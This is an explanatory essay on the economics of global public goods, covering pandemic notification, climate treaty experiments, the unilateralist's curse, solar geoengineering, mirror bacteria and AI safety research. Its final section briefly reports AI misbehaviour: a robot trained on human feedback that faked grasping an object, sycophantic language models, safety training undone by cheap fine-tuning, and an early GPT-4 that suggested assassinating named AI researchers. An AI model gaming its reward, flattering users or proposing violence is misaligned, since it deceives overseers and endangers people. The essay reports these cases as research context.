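Scientists in Botswana and South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in late November 2021. Within days, dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa. Tests of Dutch samples taken before the announcement later confirmed that the variant had already reached Europe. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans punished the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

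New Zealand's experience shows why governments are reluctant to give up border controls. But New Zealand closed its border to travellers from everywhere, which doesn't single out the country that reported the outbreak. Countries are penalised for honest reporting when others ban travel from whichever country reports first, and these bans do little for the countries that impose them if the disease has already spread elsewhere.

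The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. A country whose travel restrictions go beyond WHO's advice must explain its reasons. WHO can't punish a country for keeping such restrictions or for concealing an outbreak.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations came into force in September 2025. They add a higher alert level, the pandemic emergency, and require each country to have an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. They also set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find funding. They do not compensate countries that lose trade because they reported an outbreak promptly. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

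### Samples in exchange for vaccines

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. They postponed the most contested part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation.

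In effect, the annex would use the product of a best-shot task to reward countries for doing a weaker-link one. Scientists can't design a vaccine until somebody shares the pathogen's sequence, and a poor country has more reason to share it quickly if it expects to get doses. But the doses would arrive months after the travel bans, so they would offset only part of what a country loses by reporting.

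Negotiators haven't agreed on how binding the exchange should be. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that rich countries wanted companies and researchers to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries would then give away data without knowing who had used it or who owed them vaccines. Requiring users to register and sign a contract would solve that problem, but it might slow the research.

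Talks in September covered even more basic questions, such as which pathogens count as having pandemic potential and which laboratories should take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that countries moved closer together without reaching consensus, and that some delegations saw no reason to rush.

The delay to the PABS annex holds up the whole Pandemic Agreement, because countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

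The United States took no part in the final negotiations on the agreement and formally left WHO in January 2026. It had been WHO's largest donor, and the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. Much of WHO's support for weak links, such as training, laboratory support and outbreak response, depends on that budget. TRT World reported that the planned withdrawal had already ended WHO's collaboration on polio with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

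The withdrawal does less damage to the best-shot task than to surveillance, because American laboratories can still discover vaccines that the whole world uses. But several of the companies most likely to make those vaccines are American. Although they could voluntarily sign contracts with WHO, the US government would be outside the agreement and would not have promised to let the doses leave the country.

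## Climate change and catastrophic thresholds

Greenhouse gas emissions follow the aggregate-effort rule more closely than anything in a pandemic does, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or so. One country's increase can therefore cancel another's cut. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), 63 countries reduced their yearly emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes over the past decade, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. UNEP's latest annual assessment appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). No country can stop global warming by cutting only its own emissions, although one might try to mask it by reflecting sunlight back into space.

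Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide causes $200 of damage worldwide, and one country suffers 2% of it. Avoiding a tonne is worth $4 to that country. If it considers only its own climate damage, it will make cuts that cost less than $4 a tonne but not those that cost between $4 and $200, even though they would benefit the world.

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) starts with a model of N identical countries, each of which gains b from every unit of emissions that any country cuts. A country's cost of cutting one more unit rises in proportion to how much it has already cut.

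As in Varian's model, the gap widens with the number of countries. Here, the joint optimum for N countries is N times the cuts they make voluntarily, so ten countries would make a tenth of the cuts they should, and 190 would make about half a percent. The real gap is less extreme because a few large economies produce most emissions and also suffer a larger share of the damage.

### What a known threshold changes

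In this model, each tonne of emissions does a little harm and no single country's decision makes much difference. Barrett then adds a threshold T for total cuts. If cuts fall short of T, an abrupt change occurs, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and every country suffers a loss of X. When all the others are doing exactly their share, a country that fails to do its own causes the catastrophe for everyone, including itself.

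Barrett tested this idea with the economist Astrid Dannenberg. In the model used by Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, each country can make up to k units of cuts cheaply, at c₁ per unit. Further units cost c₂, which is much higher and represents removing carbon dioxide from the air. If the others each contribute T/N, a country does best to contribute T/N too, provided that

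X ≥ c₁k + c₂(T/N − k) − bT/N

The right-hand side is the cost of the country's share minus what it gains from its own cuts through slower gradual warming.

In their experiment, groups of ten players bought poker chips, which stood for emission cuts. The threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player if shared equally. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Buying 15 chips cost a player €6 and returned €0.75, for a net cost of €5.25. Missing the threshold cost each player €15, so if the other nine players each bought 15 chips, the tenth would end up €9.75 better off by buying 15 chips than by buying none.

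Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player can buy at most 20 chips and each costs more than it returns. As in the weakest-link experiments, everyone prefers the same equilibrium and needs only to be confident that the others will choose it. Unlike in those experiments, contributions add up, so if one player announced that they would buy only ten chips, the others could cover the missing five.

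The threat has to be large enough compared with the cost of avoiding it. If X were between €2.50 and €5.25 in this game, the group would still gain by reaching the threshold, but each player would rather skip their share even if that meant the group failed.

### Thresholds in the laboratory

The design goes back to an experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2008), which Barrett describes. Six players received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds, without talking. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing everything. If all six gave €2 every round, each would keep €20, while players who gave nothing could expect only €4. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target.

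Barrett thinks groups missed the target mainly because players couldn't communicate. He shows that a treaty could make the efficient outcome stable. Suppose all six players agree to give €20 each and one then withdraws. The other five can commit to giving €84 in total, which leaves the sixth to pay the remaining €36 or face a 90% risk of losing €40. Either way, the sixth can expect to keep only €4, compared with €20 under the treaty. This works only if everyone knows the exact target and the five can keep their commitment.

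In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution before choosing how much to give. Neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding. The 400 participants were students in Magdeburg, Germany. Each had €11 for buying chips and a separate €20 that they couldn't spend, so that nobody would leave having lost money. In some groups, players chose without knowing the exact threshold or loss, and a spinning wheel determined any unknown value afterwards.

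| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average proposed target | Average total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

When the threshold and loss were known, two groups failed, and in each of them one player gave much less than they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of success. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all of them failed.

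Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference because contributing was worthwhile at any possible value. Even a €10 loss was well above the €5.25 a player could save by giving nothing, and a player who withheld their share would still have caused the loss for certain.

An uncertain threshold removes that certainty. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each additional chip within that range reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also received the ordinary €0.05 return, for a total of €0.20. An expensive chip cost €1 but was worth €2 to the whole group, so the players again faced the usual aggregate-effort problem.

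The ten players' cheap chips could raise the total to only 100, the bottom of the range, so the group needed expensive ones to have any chance.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between T_min and T_max, eliminating the risk altogether is an equilibrium when

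X ≥ (c₂ − b)(T_max − T_min)

With the same stakes as before, this holds as long as the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips. The last chip needed to eliminate the risk costs a player €1, and the second column below, calculated from the payoffs, shows what the player gains from it.

| Threshold (chips) | Value of the last chip to its buyer | Groups that eliminated the risk | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
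|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The results for the 150 and 100–200 conditions match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

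Better climate science could help countries cooperate by narrowing the range in which the threshold might lie, but partial progress may not be enough. In the experiment, no group avoided catastrophe even when the range was reduced from 100 chips to 20. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of a tipping point may come too late for countries to cut emissions in time. They cite an estimate that the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The concentration is already above 425, so countries would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air to get back to 350.

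A larger loss can offset the effect of a wider range of possible thresholds. In the 100–200 condition, players would have had enough reason to eliminate the risk if the loss had been €95 instead of €15. For a threat of human extinction, the loss might be large enough for countries to coordinate even when they are very unsure where the threshold is.

However, that condition relies on a sharp upper limit beyond which the danger is zero. Barrett finds that coordination normally breaks down when the probability of catastrophe falls gradually, as it probably does for the climate. Countries would still do more as the stakes rose, but they would also still have an incentive to free ride. The exception is the economist Martin Weitzman's case, in which the expected loss has no upper bound. Barrett notes that every country should then want to cut emissions as fast as possible, whatever the others did.

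### The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement

If the threat of catastrophe is too uncertain to deter countries from emitting too much, a treaty can add penalties. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a 2016 paper by Barrett, compares this with a treaty that has no such penalty. Suppose each of ten countries can make a cut that costs it 1 and gives every country 0.3. If three countries cut, each gets back only 0.9, so a treaty needs at least four members to benefit them. With exactly four, each gains 0.2 and stays because the treaty would collapse without it. A fifth country stays out because its own cut would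 cost it 1 and give it only 0.3. The ten countries gain 8 in total, compared with 20 under full cooperation.

If each cut gave every country a benefit of only 0.11, the treaty would need all ten members and could keep them, but the total gain would be just 1. Voluntary treaties of this kind can attract many members only when cooperation brings little gain.

Restricting trade between members and non-members can give countries a reason to join a treaty. Suppose ten countries could join, and that staying out saves a country $4 billion while losing trade with any one partner costs it $1 billion. If seven others have joined, the country loses seven partners by staying out but only two by joining. Joining therefore preserves $5 billion in trade, which leaves the country $1 billion better off. If only six others have joined, joining preserves just $3 billion in trade, so the country stays out. A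 treaty with trade restrictions therefore has to reach a certain size before the remaining countries gain by joining.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. Every UN member state has since joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the substances the protocol controls.

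The Montreal Protocol succeeded for other reasons besides its trade restrictions. A handful of companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and substitutes were fairly cheap. American officials expected the United States to gain from phasing out the chemicals even if it acted alone, mainly through fewer skin cancers. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from producing almost everything countries trade, so members of a climate treaty that stopped trading with outsiders would do themselves much more harm, which would make the threat harder to believe.

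The Paris Agreement of 2015 sets a global goal, which the Montreal Protocol did not, but it lacks the Protocol's enforced limits. The goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own contribution and faces no penalty for missing it or for leaving. Nearly every country joined, but the United States left for the second time in January 2026. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

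UNEP measures the shortfall every year as the emissions gap, the difference between what countries have pledged and what the temperature goals require. In October 2026, it concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C by a significant margin. The best pathway it still considers possible would let warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) sets out the cuts this would take, compared with 2025 levels:

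| Year | Cut needed | Cut if countries keep all their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

The emissions gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes, more than a quarter of today's emissions, and would still be 6 billion tonnes if the aim were only to stay below 2°C. Keeping the pledges and continuing with similar effort would lead to about 2.6°C of warming by 2100, and current policies to 2.8°C, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The gap between pledges and policies narrowed in 2026, largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

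Countries have set a goal, pledged less than it requires and adopted policies that deliver less than they pledged. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment did much the same when the threshold was uncertain. But ordinary free riding could produce this pattern without any threshold, so the resemblance doesn't show that uncertainty about tipping points is holding countries back.

### When cutting emissions pays at home

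Apolitical, a platform for public servants, quotes UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, as saying, "Climate action is not philanthropy – it is national self-interest." Closing a coal plant gives the people nearby cleaner air, and solar power can replace imported fuel. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), by Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, argues that conflict between winners and losers within countries matters more to climate politics than free riding between countries. A government that gives in to its coal industry might do the same even if every other country were cutting emissions.

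There is good evidence that domestic benefits and falling costs matter. The Mail & Guardian reports that since 2015, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as UNEP's scenarios projected, and solar capacity seven times as fast. Government policies have also helped. In UNEP's review of more than 220 policy evaluations, carbon taxes and emissions trading reduced emissions by 5–13% compared with what would have happened without them. UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025) reports that warming projections have fallen from 3–3.5°C since countries adopted the Paris Agreement.

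Domestic benefits make some emissions cuts worthwhile for a country whatever other countries do. For each tonne it cuts, a country might avoid $4 in climate damage and gain cleaner air worth $30. If replacing coal costs $50 a tonne, the country loses $16 a tonne by switching. If cheaper solar panels reduce the cost to $30, it gains $4 a tonne and has reason to switch even without a treaty.

Reducing the cost of clean technology follows a different aggregation rule, closer to better-shot, because a few countries' efforts can lower the price for everyone. German subsidies created much of the early market for solar panels, and Chinese factories then made them cheap. A country that wants to reduce global emissions may therefore achieve more by making a clean technology cheaper than by spending the same amount on emissions cuts at home.

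Cheap technology has so far slowed the growth of global emissions but has not clearly reversed it. Emissions grew by an average of 0.8% a year over the past decade, and the small fall in 2025 was well within the margin of error. The world still burns more coal, oil and gas each year.

Some of the remaining cuts will have little domestic benefit. UNEP's best remaining pathway requires countries to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere this century and store it permanently, which would cost $32 trillion at $100 a tonne. This doesn't clean a city's air or replace imported fuel, so a country that pays for it gets little except its small share of the climate benefit. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment had a similar choice between cheap and expensive chips. When the threshold was between 100 and 200 and the loss was €15, 36% of them bought ten cheap chips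 and no expensive ones.

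## Dangers that a single actor can create

Cutting emissions takes effort from many countries, but some public goods depend on nobody doing a particular thing, so one actor can destroy them. For example, people have been safe from nuclear attack since 1945 because every nuclear state has refrained from launching one. Barrett classifies this as mutual restraint.

AI Impacts (2016), a research group that applied Barrett's categories to advanced AI, reproduces his summary table. His examples of mutual restraint include the non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation and bans on nuclear testing. In his view these goods need no financing, but agreements to supply them are hard to enforce.

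When a single act is enough to destroy the good, mutual restraint follows the weakest-link formula, with xᵢ equal to 1 when actor i refrains and 0 when it acts. X is then 1 only if everyone refrains. (Emission limits don't work this way, because emissions add up.)

The two kinds of good fail for different reasons, though. India wanted to be rid of smallpox but lacked the expertise, which outsiders could supply. A country builds a forbidden weapon because it expects to gain, and extra scientists and equipment would only make it more capable. Other countries could pay it to hold back, but they would have to keep paying for as long as it was able to act, and more countries might then threaten to act in order to be paid too.

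Norms can help where payment doesn't. Nuclear states have fought non-nuclear ones without using nuclear weapons, even when those weapons would have given them a military advantage. AI Impacts, following Barrett, attributes this to a taboo, which states observe because one that broke it would lose its reputation and might set off a nuclear war.

### The number of capable actors

If each of n actors independently acts with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten actors at 5% each, the chance is about 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each actor's probability would have to be about 0.5%.

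One unreliable actor can account for most of the risk. If nine actors each have a 0.5% chance of acting and the tenth has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one acts is 33%. Lowering the tenth actor's chance to 0.5% reduces the overall risk to 5%, while making the other nine perfectly safe only reduces it to 30%.

The formula overstates the risk if actors tend to make the same choice. If all ten act together or not at all, the risk is only 5%. The formula also ignores that one country's act can provoke others, as when a rival's nuclear programme leads a country to start its own.

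Countries dealt with leftover smallpox virus partly by reducing the number of laboratories that held it. Barrett (2008), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, recounts that laboratories destroyed or transferred their stocks until, by 1983, only one American and one Russian centre were known to hold any. Eradication had made this more urgent because people had stopped getting vaccinated.

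In 1998, WHO asked its members whether to destroy the last stocks of smallpox virus. Russia wanted to keep its samples, four countries including the United States were undecided, and the other 74 that replied favoured destruction. The US then decided to keep its stock for research into vaccines and drugs, in case somebody else had hidden samples. WHO's members agreed to delay destruction for three years and later extended the delay, and both countries still hold the virus. The two holders had more control over the decision than other members throughout, even though an accidental release would endanger everyone.

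### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning actors can also cause this kind of harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that all want what is best for the world and can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen conclude that the particles would do more harm than good, but the most optimistic country disagrees and releases them, which decides the matter for everyone.

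In their model, an initiative has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N actors estimates it as V plus a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Let F(d) be the probability that an error is no larger than d. If V is negative, an actor wrongly goes ahead when its error is larger than −V, so the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose an action's true value, V, is −1, and each actor goes ahead if its own estimate of V is positive. The errors in these estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single actor goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does is 58% with five actors and 97% with twenty. The group is biased towards action even though no individual is, because the highest estimate decides the outcome and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

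This is the same problem as the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Real governments read much of the same research, so their errors are less independent than in the model. This weakens the curse, but a mistake in the shared research could mislead all of them at once.

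Giving every actor a veto would create the opposite problem. If the initiative is beneficial (V = +1) and any of the five actors can block it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly do so. Bostrom and colleagues also count this as the unilateralist's curse and mention vetoes in the UN Security Council as possible examples.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor that could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. They describe three ways to follow this principle.

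The first is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not settle the disagreement, and sometimes the information is itself hazardous, as with instructions for making a virus more dangerous.

An actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. It asks what the initiative is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest, because that is when its decision matters most. If everyone else has considered the initiative and declined, that is evidence against going ahead. In one version of the model, where the initiative's value and the actors' estimation errors are equally variable, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

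The third way is for each actor to keep their own opinion but leave the decision to the group, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow existing law or hold a majority vote. In the example with five actors and V = −1, a majority vote reduces the chance of a wrong decision from 58% to 3%. But it also makes the group more likely to miss a good initiative. At V = +1, a vote wrongly rejects the initiative 3% of the time, whereas five actors deciding separately would almost never all reject it.

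It isn't obvious who should vote. A vote among capable actors leaves out those who thought the technology too dangerous to develop and everyone else it would affect. An actor that intends to go ahead whatever the result also has a doubtful claim to a vote.

Scientists have sometimes waited for a group decision. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines.

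The main objection to the principle is that people have done a great deal of good by defying their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so under the principle it seems he should have kept quiet. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that the historical record favours unilateral action.

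Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They also suggest that people used to defer too much to authority, so the unilateralist's curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Scientists today win prizes for being first and original, so there is less excess caution for the curse to offset.

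The historical objection is strong for leaks and unpopular theories, where other people can usually recover from a mistake. It is much weaker for acts that could end civilisation, because our historical record couldn't include such a failure and a long run of smaller successes wouldn't make up for one.

### Solar geoengineering and the free driver

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The leading proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the stratosphere from high-altitude aircraft. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did something similar and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for a year or two.

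Barrett classes geoengineering as a single best effort, like asteroid deflection. If any one country would gain more than the project costs, he expects somebody to try it. Even if no country would gain that much, a few might share the cost.

The cost estimates Barrett used ranged from $1 billion to $8 billion a year, while climate change was expected to cost the United States about $2.5 billion a year. On those figures, the US would profit from acting alone only if the lower cost estimates were right. Expected costs have stayed fairly low since then. The book *Geoengineering* puts the early years of deployment in the single-digit billions of dollars a year. Wake Smith, a researcher at Yale, estimated in 2020 that each degree of cooling would cost about $18 billion a year over the century.

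That is less than 0.1% of the American economy and about 0.5% of India's. Ignoring side effects, either country could gain if a degree of warming cost it a larger share than that. The side effects could include changed rainfall and damage to the ozone layer, and the oceans would keep getting more acidic.

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls this a free-driver problem. Compared with cutting emissions, cooling is so cheap that each country could choose the amount it wants, and the others would have to live with the result. If country i prefers a level xᵢ and nobody can undo the cooling, the outcome is

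y = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

This is the best-shot formula, but here it leads to too much supply instead of too little, because the act is cheap and countries disagree about how much they want. Sharing evidence can help with the unilateralist's curse, but it won't resolve disagreements that come from different interests. For example, a hot country and a cold one may agree on every forecast and still prefer different temperatures.

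Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2°C of cooling. Following Weitzman, suppose also that each degree too much harms a country three times as much as each degree too little.

| How the countries decide | Cooling | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | 0°C | 3.7 |
| Three-quarters majority to increase cooling | 0.2°C | 3.5 |
| Simple majority | 0.5°C | 4.4 |
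| Each acts alone | 2°C | 18.9 |

Weitzman proves that when too much is three times as bad as too little, the best rule is to require three quarters of the votes for an increase and one quarter for a decrease. The result depends on every country having the same ratio. He proposes an international assembly that votes this way, perhaps with votes in proportion to population, and admits that the idea is almost surely naive. With votes in that proportion, India and China, which have about 35% of the world's people, could together block any increase, while the United States would have about 4% of the votes. The proposal does avoid dividing up the cost, the hardest part of climate negotiations.

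### How likely is one country to act alone?

Unilateral cooling is harder than its low price suggests. Naked Capitalism's *Climate engineering carries serious national security risks* (2024) points out that building the aircraft fleet would take years and that a billionaire who tried it would soon run out of money. A government could afford it, but the flights would have to continue year after year because the particles fall out of the stratosphere. Other powers would therefore have time to object, impose sanctions or attack the aircraft. A small country would probably need the support of a large one.

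Opponents might also be able to warm the planet back up, though Weitzman assumes this would be difficult. *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2018) examines the case where they can. This ability could restrain the free driver or lead to a clash. Harvard's Salata Institute (2024) also warns that unilateral deployment could cause instability and possibly conflict.

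These obstacles make a sudden decision by one small country unlikely. They would do less to stop a major power, or a group of countries suffering from extreme heat. Barrett doubts that countries could keep a promise never to use geoengineering, because they would be most tempted to break it when the climate was changing abruptly.

It is also unclear whether restraint is the right goal. The Salata Institute reports that moderate amounts of solar geoengineering consistently reduce climate risks in models, while Gilman argues in *Hazy Ideas* for a pause on deliberate deployment. A country that cooled the planet slightly might be supplying a public good or destroying one, depending on which view is correct.

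No government has announced a plan to deploy the technology, but some are paying for research. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to climate-cooling research, including small outdoor experiments. Harvard researchers abandoned a planned balloon experiment in 2024 after long opposition.

Private companies have gone further in some respects. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, sells credits for releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons, in amounts far too small to affect the climate. After it launched balloons in Mexico without permission, the Mexican government said in 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles and says it would deploy them only for governments. By selling a finished system, a company like Stardust could increase the number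 of countries able to cool the planet, though it can't easily cool the planet by itself.

The rules on geoengineering are patchy. Tennessee and Florida have banned it within their borders. In 2010, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to hold off on large-scale projects, but the request isn't binding and the United States isn't a member. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, countries couldn't agree to set up an expert group on the subject.

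### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for instance. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. It might spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

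In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in the journal *Science*. They called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and on funders not to support attempts to do so, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards making mirror cells. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require major technical advances.

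A mistake with mirror bacteria would be much harder to reverse than one with solar geoengineering. If a country stops releasing particles into the stratosphere, they will be gone within a few years, although temperatures would then rise quickly. Bacteria reproduce, so a single escape might be permanent.

Restraint should still be easier to achieve with mirror cells, because scientists would give up little. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Since nobody can make such a cell yet, no laboratory or company would have to abandon a working product.

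Deciding where research should stop is difficult. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that would assemble mirror proteins, could help produce drugs but would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. If many laboratories take such intermediate steps, the final step will become cheaper and more of them will be able to take it. The scientists' call has no legal force, so a laboratory that thought the danger was exaggerated could still go ahead wherever the law and its funders allowed.

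## AI safety research

AI safety research produces knowledge of how to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. One laboratory's published finding can benefit everyone, so the research looks like a best-shot good. As with vaccine design, though, discovery isn't enough, because someone also has to disclose the method, it has to work on other developers' systems, and those developers have to accept the drawbacks of using it.

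### Which rules apply to AI safety

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies each of Hirshleifer's three rules to a different part of AI safety.

| Part of AI safety | Rule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Research breakthroughs | Best shot | None given |
| Shared standards for assessing safety | Aggregate effort | Limits on ozone-depleting chemicals |
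| Basic safeguards and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI | Weakest link | Disease surveillance |

Their examples of breakthroughs are formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) and techniques that keep a system behaving well when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. They recommend concentrating resources on a few key technical problems and making sure the solutions reach everyone.

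The mapping is a starting point for further research, and the paper doesn't test it. Its weakest part is probably the middle row. Writing a standard is closer to a best-shot good, because one good standard is enough for everybody. Participation matters when developers have to comply, and Blomquist and colleagues worry that developers might move to countries with lighter rules. If a few such countries could undo the work of the rest, compliance would be closer to a weaker-link good than to an aggregate-effort one.

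De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, put most weight on whether acting in the group's interest is also in each actor's own interest. According to de Neufville's summary, the difficulty of collective action also depends on whether one actor or many determine the outcome, and on whether anyone can be excluded from the benefits. Interests are usually easiest to align when a good is non-rival but excludable, because its supplier can charge for it.

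A safety method is excludable if its discoverer keeps it secret. The discoverer can then use it to win customers, which is a reason to pay for the research, but everyone else's systems remain as unsafe as before.

### How training from human feedback spread

The best-known safety method to have gone through all four steps is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. People watched about 900 pairs of short clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A program called a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned by trial and error to get high scores from it.

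OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022, it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach.

The researchers published their methods, which transferred well because most language models have a similar design and other developers could hire their own people to compare answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta used versions of them. In 2023, researchers at Stanford published a simpler variant that needed no separate reward model, which made it easier for small teams to use.

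Adoption also took little computing power. For the largest model in OpenAI's 2022 work, the additional training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. This training made the product much better, so developers didn't need a law or treaty to make them adopt it.

Training from human feedback has serious weaknesses because it rewards whatever people approve of, and people can be wrong. In the 2017 research, a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. Language models trained on human approval tend to flatter their users, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. In experiments by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), training from human feedback made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers without making the model better at the tasks.

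Safety training is also easy to undo. In 2023, researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

The same technique can even make a system more dangerous. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it.

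This history is good evidence that a safety method can spread quickly when it is cheap and customers like the result, but much weaker evidence about methods that cost more or make a product less attractive.

### From disclosure to adoption

Disclosure is almost exactly a best-shot good, because one laboratory can publish a result for everybody. But when a finding could also help people do harm, the unilateralist's curse applies.

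Guest and colleagues suggest sharing such findings only with groups that work on reducing risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. This limits the harm, but it also withholds the method from developers outside those groups, who may need it most.

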